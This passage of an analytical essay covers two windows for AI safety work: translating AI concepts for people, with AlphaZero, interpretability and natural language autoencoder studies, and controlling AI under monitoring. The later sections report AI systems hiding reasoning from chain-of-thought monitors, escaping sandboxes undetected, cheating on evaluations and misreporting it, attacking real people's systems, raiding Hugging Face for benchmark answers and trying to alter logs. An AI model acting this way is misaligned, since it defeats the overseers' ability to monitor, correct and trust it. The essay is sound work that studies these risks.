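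v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

The researchers favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They searched only positions where a clearly stronger version of AlphaZero and a weaker one disagreed about the best move. Any difference between the two versions was something AlphaZero had learned late.

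This produced thousands of candidate vectors, many of them useless because they described ideas people already had or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. For comparison, they trained the same version on random positions. The test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

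The researchers next filtered for novelty. They compared AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games with its activations on the same number of positions from human games, and kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's vector more accurately. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates survived both filters.

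The four students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

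All four players' scores rose, from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Three players had only 12 puzzles in each phase and the fourth had 16, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. No comparison group practised on ordinary positions, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the gain may have come from practice or luck.

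The players' comments are better evidence that they had learned something. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which invites Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then goes to the natural square, but the pawn move has weakened the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. After seeing the reason for AlphaZero's bishop move, the grandmaster called it clever. On that concept, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

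Every part of this plan was familiar to a strong player. The combination was new, and so was the willingness to break the rule against trading a queen for lesser pieces. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as important in a given position, giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. If they are right, the ideas these grandmasters learned were not very alien.

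Teaching did not always work. One player studied a concept that involved giving up material for space, and found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. Sometimes a grandmaster wrote down AlphaZero's move as a possibility but chose another, perhaps out of habit.

The study shows that people can learn at least some ideas from a system well beyond them, so the window need not close when AI passes human level. It is harder to say how far past that point the window stays open, because chess makes translation easier. Games have winners, which provides an independent test of whether a chess concept is useful, but there is no such test for a concept like honesty. The students were also among the strongest players alive, and each spent a long time on a few dozen puzzles. Furthermore, part of AlphaZero's advantage comes from how much it can calculate,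 which people can't learn from lessons.

The researchers could also choose which concepts to teach, and this may be the biggest difference. They needed only a handful that worked and could discard the rest. Someone checking whether an AI is safe needs to understand whichever concepts the AI uses when it makes dangerous decisions, even if those are the hardest to teach.

### Models that teach their own concepts

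AlphaZero could not answer questions, but Schut, Been Kim and colleagues suggested that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see how it responded. A language model can also hold a conversation with the learner. In another paper, Kim and colleagues propose this kind of teaching, which they call agentic interpretability.

Vocabulary is one obstacle, because a model may have a concept that no human word quite fits, and using the nearest word can cause misunderstanding. Neologism learning, which Kim and John Hewitt developed with Robert Geirhos, adds a new word to the model's vocabulary to stand for the concept. "Machine good", for example, could mean good by the model's own standard for an answer. A person could ask the model to explain or use the word, and so find out where the model's standard differs from a human one. This is a modest form of concept translation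 that lets people talk about the model's concept without forcing it into a human category.

Kim and colleagues propose testing what a person has learned from a model by asking for predictions. For example, if the model explains that it prefers answers in flowery language, the person predicts how it would rate new answers, and the researchers compare those predictions with the model's actual ratings. If nobody can check the concept directly, the researchers can measure whether the person gets better at a task such as playing chess. Both tests are stricter than asking whether an explanation felt clear. But someone could predict the model well in ordinary cases and badly in unusual ones. The same gap between easy and hard cases makes honest reporters difficult to train.

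A model that is willing to teach people may still do it badly. Kim and colleagues note that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. They hope that the person's questions will help both work out the reasons. Their proposal is still mostly a research plan. Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so they suggest using language models as stand-in students while developing the method. Schut and colleagues also used a network as a stand-in student in their chess study, but they warn that teaching a network may be quite different from teaching a person.

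The "crucial window" that Kim and colleagues describe requires models to be cooperative and to have mostly human-level knowledge, and either condition could fail without the other. A model could stay cooperative but become too advanced to explain itself, or it could start misleading people while its concepts were still simple. Their standard of cooperation is also modest, since they observed in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception. For high-stakes uses, where a model might be deceptive, they recommend methods that examine its internals directly.

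### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders are one attempt to get plain English out of a model's internals without asking the model to describe itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2026. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, set out how they work before criticising them:

1. Researchers run the model they want to study on some text. At one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, they record the activations as a long list of numbers, h.
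2. They insert h into a copy of the model, at the point where a word would normally enter, and prompt the copy to describe it. This copy, the verbalizer, writes four or five short fragments of English.
3. A shortened copy of the model, the reconstructor, receives only those fragments and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ as close as possible to h.

The idea is that if the English contains enough information to rebuild the activations, it must have captured much of what was in them. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

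1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E means the average over many examples, and h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The method scores between about 0.6 and 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

The score doesn't depend on whether the text is readable, so the verbalizer could in principle write gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode. To avoid this, the Anthropic researchers first train the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalise it for drifting from the style of those summaries.

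The method has produced some discoveries. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's text mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. An early version of Claude also responded to an English speaker as if the person were Russian. The verbalizer's text pointed to this and led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the responses.

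The text also contains made-up claims, and further training does not reduce them. According to Munigety's summary of the original work, claims about general themes hold up more often than specific claims, and claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text are more reliable than those that appear once. The Anthropic researchers therefore recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

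### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that the score measures the wrong thing. A description can pick something out and still be false. "The blue house on the corner, where the spy lives" will get a visitor to the right door whether or not a spy lives there.

They give an example in the style of a verbalizer's output, in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words "sorry" and "unfortunately", which would make the claim about softening bad news unnecessary. Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then lower the score only if the new wording happened to change the reconstructed numbers. Yet the claim about what the model is doing is the part a safety researcher would care about.

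The Anthropic researchers deleted individual claims about the input text and found that losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Among false claims, losing one that was nearly right did more damage than losing an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, but they suggest that the score is at least weakly connected to truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score is really connected to closeness, since true statements about a text are usually the closest to it. They also point out that the experiment covered only claims about the input text, and none about the model's own reasoning.

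*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested the problem on a publicly available verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in its explanations to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The explanations as a whole did well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 per cent of the specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. Most of the specific facts seem to have been missing from the activations, which would mean the verbalizer was filling in details around a correct general idea.

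Dingeto also found a worse problem, though only in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were all known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false statements that looked like ordinary English carried other information, as if "the door was red" meant that the hero was a sailor. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never been paired with that verbalizer, the share of these false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent.

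Such codes may be rare in large models. The Anthropic researchers looked for them in their own system by paraphrasing the explanations, which should break a code that depends on exact wording, and found little sign of any. Such a code would be a bad way for concept translation to fail, because people would wrongly think they had understood.

Šekrst and Geld think the sensible advice to confirm important claims in another way fails where it matters most. Researchers can check whether a model planned a rhyme, but they have nothing to compare the explanation with when it describes a hidden goal in a real model. Claims that a model believes it is being tested are an intermediate case. When the Anthropic researchers made test prompts more realistic, the verbalizer's reports of such a belief changed as expected. This shows that something inside the model differs between tests and real use, but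 the experiments do not distinguish a belief about being tested from a reaction to prompts that look artificial.

### Attempts at more faithful text

Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers report the part of a description that identifies an activation separately from the part that says what the activation does, and label the second part a hypothesis until someone tests it on the model. They also suggest a quick test based on the rhyming experiment. A researcher edits the claim about what the activation does, then reconstructs an activation from each version of the description. If the two reconstructions barely differ, the score gave the claim no support. If they do differ, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld have not tried this on a set of real explanations. The test would also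 leave some doubt because, as they argue, different descriptions can predict the same change in behaviour.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented details. Many verbalizers answer questions about an activation directly, so when an answer is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the information was missing or the verbalizer misused it. Zhao and colleagues used two models instead. The first tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation without seeing any question, and the second answers questions using only that reconstruction, which people can inspect. The researchers trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserved the main idea, the details, and any names and numbers.

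This improved answers about the main idea by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best earlier method they tested, and answers about details by up to 9.3. It also invented patients' names much less often when reading activations from medical summaries. They did not compare it directly with natural language autoencoders. The best versions scored only a little over 0.6 out of 1, on texts of at most 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), and about a third of their reconstructions were very repetitive.

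A model with 4 billion parameters did this well on activations from a model with 24 billion, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a weaker assistant to explain a stronger AI. But Zhao and colleagues recovered the content of the larger model's input, which is much easier to check than the model's conclusions.

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study. During training, Dingeto adds small components that predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model gets a better training score when the predictions are correct. This encourages the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In the artificial scenarios, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model became only negligibly worse at predicting text.

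The results were mixed on Pythia-160M, a very small language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto trained simple new detectors to tell from the activations whether a text contained certain chosen words. The detectors' scores rose from between 0.77 and 0.80 to at least 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only about 45 per cent of the time, though it almost never did so without the new training.

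Olah and his co-authors warned, in a passage that Hubinger quotes, that training a model to look right when viewed through an interpretability tool may teach it to fool the people using the tool. Something like this happened by accident in one of Dingeto's runs. With 512 rare words to detect, the added components scored well by always predicting that a word was absent, and the model's activations became no easier to read. Dingeto noticed because the new detectors, which were not used in training, failed. Giving rare words more weight in the scoring fixed the problem.

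Zhao and colleagues knew the original text, and Dingeto chose the facts in advance, so both methods help most with concepts that people already have. Nobody can write training labels for a concept that no human has thought of, and an English description of it would have to use words that do not quite fit. The grandmasters learned from examples, without labels or a description, and the researchers tested them by asking for AlphaZero's next move. The same approach might work for alien concepts outside chess, but it requires examples simple enough for people to study and an AI that answers honestly about new cases.

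## What ends the period in which AI can be used under monitoring

Control does not require people to understand an AI's concepts. A developer who cannot follow an AI's ideas may still notice that it is copying files it has no reason to touch, and stop it. How long this keeps working depends on the AI's abilities, the safeguards, and how much of the AI's reasoning the developer can read.

### What supporters of control claim

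A scheming AI would behave well during any test of whether it was aligned. Supporters of control therefore assume the worst about the AI's motives and ask what it could get away with. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, plays the part of the misaligned AI. If the team cannot cause serious harm, and the AI is no better than the team at planning attacks, the developer can use the AI whatever its goals are.

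Developers will find it hard to know that the AI is no better than the red team at planning attacks. Critics point out that a developer could keep concluding that its safeguards work right up to the first model that outwits the red team. Redwood Research proposes testing how well the AI devises strategies in many other settings, then using the results to make a cautious estimate of its ability to plan attacks. That is easier than getting the AI to reveal its best plan of attack. But the estimate will be too low if the AI does badly on purpose, so the developer has to test for that as well.

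The two speakers in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* agree that control has a second purpose, learning from failures. An AI caught trying to escape would give researchers something to study and might change how the public responds.

None of this extends to strong superintelligence. Redwood thinks control measures that don't look inside the AI are very unlikely to work at that level, and that building such a system safely would take alignment or methods that use its internals. The supporter in the dialogue also grants that nobody can be confident in control far in advance, because developers might train AI very differently by then, or its mix of abilities might make it harder to control. Control also works only while people keep it up, and this speaker worries that a laboratory might mistake a controlled AI for an aligned one and relax.

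Redwood expects control to become burdensome before it becomes impossible, because stronger AI needs tighter restrictions, which make it less useful. In one Redwood scenario, models can eventually be trusted to do little except solve narrow mathematics problems or write code that comes with a formal proof, and building stronger ones is no longer worth the effort of containing them. So the control window could close without any AI having escaped.

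### Whether there is a window at all

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the window exists. Getting out of danger may take something drastic, such as solving alignment or stopping the race to superintelligence. An AI that could do this might also understand people, computers and its own training well enough to defeat its safeguards. A weaker AI would be safe to use but would not change much.

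Supporters reply that AI can do a lot of valuable work without fully automating research. The supporter in the dialogue gives the examples of greatly improving computer security, building tools that make control easy for other developers to use, and producing demonstrations of misalignment alarming enough to help people agree on how careful to be. These examples are reasonable, though the supporter doesn't present the first two as clearly necessary for success.

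Redwood was originally more optimistic about faster research, and thought AI might speed up machine-learning research thirtyfold just by turning people's ideas into finished experiments quickly and cheaply. But at that speed, a project that now takes six months would take six days. Each researcher would need a worthwhile new idea every six days, or would have to run five month-long projects at once. Experiments also need computing power, which AI labour does not supply. Redwood's side answered that AI could run many of the experiments on small models, but conceded that a thirtyfold speed-up looked less plausible if people had to supply all the high-level ideas.

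The concession weakens the reply in the case that matters most, a thirtyfold speed-up. To reach it, the whole system would have to be about as broadly capable as a quite good human researcher, while thinking several times faster and with many copies running. A window probably exists for smaller speed-ups, but for a thirtyfold one it exists only if safeguards can hold against a large, fast workforce of good researchers.

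AI is already useful without full automation. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote to the prime minister about AI's role in AI research. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the letter reports that Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day. Neither figure separates safety research from work that makes AI more capable, and many of the letter's statistics are developers' own estimates.

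### Why readable reasoning matters

Google DeepMind currently argues that its models are not capable enough to scheme successfully. In *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, it expects that argument to stop holding as its models become more dangerous, and plans to rely instead on monitoring the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Scheming well takes complicated reasoning, which would probably show up in the text.

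Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed series of layers to produce each piece of text. Within that series, information cannot flow from a later layer back to an earlier one. To build on a late result, a model has to write it down and read it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that the longest chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the written text, though short ones need not.

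Monitorability is how reliably an observer can infer what a model is doing from its visible reasoning, actions or internal states. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a May 2026 AISI report, examines how long AI can be used under monitoring, drawing on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. It concludes that oversight depends on features of current AI that developers could easily lose, such as reasoning in text, and that many of them are likely to erode unless somebody acts. It identifies more than twenty ways these features could erode. Its estimates cover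 the period before AI fully automates AI research, which is roughly the period when anyone would rely on control.

The same researchers were fairly positive about how well oversight works now. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, states that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor's personal view was that current oversight is "pretty decent" and that people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad.

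By December the institute was more worried. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on pre-release tests of new models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

### Reasoning that people cannot see

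One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best model tested before it reached about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can now miss a much larger piece of reasoning than before, although solving a competition problem is not the same as planning sabotage, and 40 minutes is a small part of a long project.

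OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and that nobody intended this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring a model's thoughts to keep getting harder.

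Training can also accidentally make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) shows that faulty training rewards can have this effect. It also lists other causes that researchers have proposed, such as penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags, or letting the written reasoning leak into the material used for grading. In both of these cases, the model's reward depends partly on how its reasoning looks.

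Developers might also deliberately replace written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal states and produces no text until it answers. AISI thinks this would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight, but the experts it interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

### Reasoning that people cannot rely on

A model could also write plenty of reasoning but leave out whatever would give it away. Early in 2026 this looked like a distant problem. Researchers from OpenAI and several universities gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about their reasoning, such as a word to avoid. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the models followed these instructions in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Larger models did better, but *Reasoning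 Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the researchers' own summary, adds that success fell with harder problems and with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). OpenAI found these results reassuring.

AISI's December tests found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reports. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in normal use.

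Models also leave things out of their chain of thought without being told to. In July AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes cheated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), they often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and when asked afterwards they described it as wrong less than half the time. Stronger models did not cheat more often, which AISI took as a sign that training affects cheating more than capability does. AISI also thinks some of the models may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

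Even reasoning that openly discusses an action can be a poor guide to why the model took it. AISI studied an incident in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people's systems during a test. When the researchers repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. In its reasoning, the model wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one, as The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports. A monitor reading this reasoning could see the attack coming, but a developer who believed the explanation would try to fix the model's understanding of its surroundings, which was probably not the main problem.

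If nobody can rely on a model's reasoning, a monitor has to judge the model by its actions. *Loss of Oversight* treats this as a minimum level of protection, insufficient by itself because it works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. AISI tested monitoring of actions by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI did not name.

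These percentages exaggerate the danger in some respects. AISI had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, and the model refused to attempt an escape in 64 per cent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about one run in six. The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. These caveats do less to explain the rise from below 15 per cent, because AISI used the same measure for every model. Where the sandbox is weak, a monitor that sees only actions now offers much less protection than it did.

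### Tests and overseers

A safety test is informative only if the AI behaves in it as it would elsewhere. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. The first two results show only that the models thought about being evaluated, but the OpenAI result shows a change in behaviour.

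An AI that can recognise tests is less of a problem for control than for alignment, because people play the attacker in a control evaluation, so the AI cannot spoil the result by behaving well. But the developer also has to estimate how good the AI would be at attacking, and an AI that recognises the test could hide its ability. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether a model's good behaviour in a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave, means anything.

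Monitoring also requires a person or another AI to watch the AI. Axios reports that one researcher who analysed a break-in by an OpenAI model thought agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. It is already typical for one leading AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning, but the reviewer may share the faults of the agent it reviews. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. One is that the monitor catches harm, which it may fail to do if it is too weak or colludes with the model.

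AISI's letter to the prime minister warns that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors that these miss could affect the next generation of models. The sceptic in the control dialogue suggests that an AI could also weaken human oversight by setting a laboratory's staff against one another, for example with complaints that inspections violate its privacy. The supporter would regularly show employees AI outputs that they ought to report, and check whether they report them.

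### Restoring or replacing what is lost

Some of the lost monitorability can be recovered through training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability is Trainable*, reward a model for written reasoning that makes its output easier to predict. For one prompt x, the model produces n pieces of reasoning, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · log [ π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / ((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)) ]

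Here π is the probability that the model gives to an output, and |oᵢ| is the output's length. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average of the four is 0.35, so the ratio is about 2.3 and the reward is positive. If the output were equally likely after all four, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the output. Another constraint limits how much training can change which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. This discourages the model from inventing a private code, a problem Dingeto found in verbalizers.

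The researchers first trained a large open model to write shorter reasoning, which uses less compute but gives a monitor less information. Their method then recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions, while keeping 80 per cent of the compute savings. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24 per cent. They also tested a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it so well that a monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of the cheating. After training, the monitor caught 37 per cent, with few false alarms, and the model's rate of cheating fell from 86 to 27 per cent.

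These are real improvements, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. The researchers had also caused the damage themselves, so they knew what a repair should achieve. Making written reasoning more informative may help little in monitoring a model like Astra, which can solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning.

For models that do not write their reasoning, monitors may be able to read internal states instead. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, asked very small language models questions, hinted at the answer in the prompt, and tried to detect when the hint had changed a model's answer. Some models wrote out their reasoning, some used latent reasoning and some answered directly. A simple detector trained on the activations at the answer performed well most consistently across all three types. Monitors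 that read written reasoning could match it on mathematics.

The detector needed labelled examples, which the researchers got by running each question with and without the hint. Nobody can label scheming this way, because no simple change to the prompt removes a hidden objective. The detectors also did worse on new sets of everyday-knowledge questions, though they mostly kept working on new mathematics. *Loss of Oversight* similarly calls methods that look inside models a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for what other methods may lose.

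### OpenAI's agents in 2026

OpenAI has run into several of these problems. In July, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long-running tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. Its pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. In another case, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark.

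In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the internal use and training of its most advanced models, the work it considered riskiest. Under the new rules, automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff who cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes must pause the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's goals. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in the chain of thought.

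OpenAI also now requires its strongest safeguards for any work involving its Astra models, because it decided they might have a critical level of cyber capability. A significant number of workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to environments that met the new standard, with safety and alignment work given priority. OpenAI also put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, Axios reports.

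OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed unwanted behaviour by AI agents within a few months.

凤凰网 reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's agents stayed transparent when they tried to alter their own logs or weaken monitoring of internal work. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with their reasoning. OpenAI has also begun testing its monitors against recorded and simulated attempts to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

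These incidents do not establish that the control window has closed. *Loss of Oversight* says that developers could probably have prevented some past failures with techniques they already had. A company can fail to control an AI that is controllable in principle. The remedies also have drawbacks. A paused workload produces nothing, and Redwood expects staying safe to become more burdensome until control is no longer worthwhile.

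## Whether the two windows overlap and which closes first

Until developers know they can trust an AI, they need both windows open to use it for concept translation. People have to be able to follow what it tells them, and the developers have to be able to stop it if it is working against them. The overlap begins when the second window opens and lasts until either one closes. It is narrower than the sweet spot in *AI for AI safety*, because an AI can be useful and safely contained without anyone understanding its concepts.

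### A threshold model

Some invented numbers illustrate how the edges interact. Suppose capability is a single number and both windows open at 10. People lose the ability to follow the AI's concepts at 40, and control fails at 80. The overlap then runs from 10 to 40. If capability doubles every three months, it takes three months to get from 10 to 20 and another three to reach 40, so the overlap lasts six months. For any doubling time D,

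overlap = D × log₂(earlier closing edge ÷ later opening edge)

A zero or negative answer means that the windows do not overlap.

Now suppose better monitoring raises the level at which control fails from 80 to 160. The control window grows from nine months to twelve, which may be valuable for other work. The overlap stays at six months because legibility still ends at 40.

The result changes if the closing edges are reversed, so that control fails at 40 and legibility lasts until 80. The overlap is again six months, but raising control's edge to 80 extends it to nine. Raising that edge further, to 160, adds nothing because legibility still ends at 80. Better control therefore gives people more time for concept translation only if control would otherwise have ended first.

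When the windows open matters too. If AI became useful for concept translation only at 25, the original six months would shrink to about two. Some evidence suggests it will become useful late. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. They estimate that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would score 50. With so few pairs, the model's score has a sampling error of about five percentage points, so the model may have been only slightly better than guessing. Proposals for experiments are probably also easier to judge than proposals about what a concept means.

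In a later essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith gives a more practical reason why the window might open late. An AI may be capable of a job well before anyone gets it to do that job. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Getting a model to do any particular task well also takes a lot of task-specific work. All of this seems at least as true of concept translation.

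Sharp thresholds are also a simplification. *AI for AI safety* notes in a footnote that the risk of losing control varies in likelihood and severity, and that a developer who could use an AI safely might still choose not to use it safely. The control window can therefore close at a lower capability level than it would for a more careful developer.

### When the hard problem appears late

The six-month figure in the example is right only if there is something worth studying from the start. But at a capability of 10 or 20, an AI's concepts may closely match human ones, and a translation method could look excellent only because nobody had tested it on difficult concepts. So the model needs a third threshold, the capability at which hard-to-translate concepts first appear.

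If the first hard concepts appear at a capability of 30, legibility ends 3 × log₂(40 ÷ 30), or about 1.25, months later. Researchers have assistants they can understand and control for six months, but for nearly five of those months they have no example of the problem they most need to solve. If hard concepts appeared only at 45, researchers would already be unable to follow the AI when they saw the first one.

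Raising the level at which control ends doesn't help here, because legibility ends first. Raising the end of legibility from 40 to 60 would take a fairly modest improvement in explaining AI concepts, and it would extend the time available for the hard concepts from 1.25 months to three.

There is also reason to expect this period to be short. Legibility ends when an AI relies on too many concepts that people cannot learn, so the change that makes the hard problem available for study also eventually closes the window. On Olah's curve, both happen somewhere beyond human level, and the time between them depends on how gradually the alien concepts build up. The chess study gives some hope that the change is gradual, since the ideas grandmasters learned from AlphaZero were mostly new combinations of familiar ones.

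Researchers could start earlier if some other system posed the same difficulty. For example, a weak model could stand in for people and a stronger one for the alien AI. For concept translation, though, both models learned from human writing, so the strong one may only be better at using the same concepts. Carlsmith describes a related approach for when people can judge problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. Researchers can train an AI on level 1, test it on level 2, and take the result as evidence about level 3. A commenter objected that the AI may have learned to produce work that looks good to people, in which case it would go wrong only on level 3, like the human simulator in the diamond vault. Carlsmith also notes that the test fails on a scheming AI.

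A narrow superhuman system such as AlphaZero avoids that last problem. Some of its ideas were new to the best human players, it is harmless, and researchers had it years before any general AI reached a comparable level. Researchers can use it to test whether people can learn an AI's concepts. But it has no concept of honesty or of people remaining in charge, so they can't use it to practise finding those concepts in an AI's ontology. Work on such systems could leave researchers much better prepared for the final 1.25 months, but would not replace the work needed then.

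The AI doing the research can also be different from the AI under study. An assistant at 20 could examine a model at 35 that had no tasks and no contact with the outside world. Carlsmith expects that even a superintelligence would be much easier to contain if people only scanned its internals. If so, people could control an AI they only study up to a higher level than one they put to work. Studying a stronger model this way could extend the research if control is the limit. It would help less if legibility is the limit, because people would still have to understand the assistant's reports on the stronger model.

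### If legibility ends first

Control does not depend on understanding an AI's concepts, and developers can tighten the restrictions on an AI as it grows stronger. People have no comparable way to increase their own understanding. An AI's results can also baffle people without putting anyone in danger, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did.

If that is right, there will be a period when AI is opaque but still controllable. In the example it lasts three months, from 40 to 80. During this period, developers could use the AI for work that experiments or formal proofs can check. Carlsmith is more optimistic about safely getting this kind of work from an untrusted AI than about getting philosophical argument. But if the AI explained what its own concepts meant, people would have to trust the explanation.

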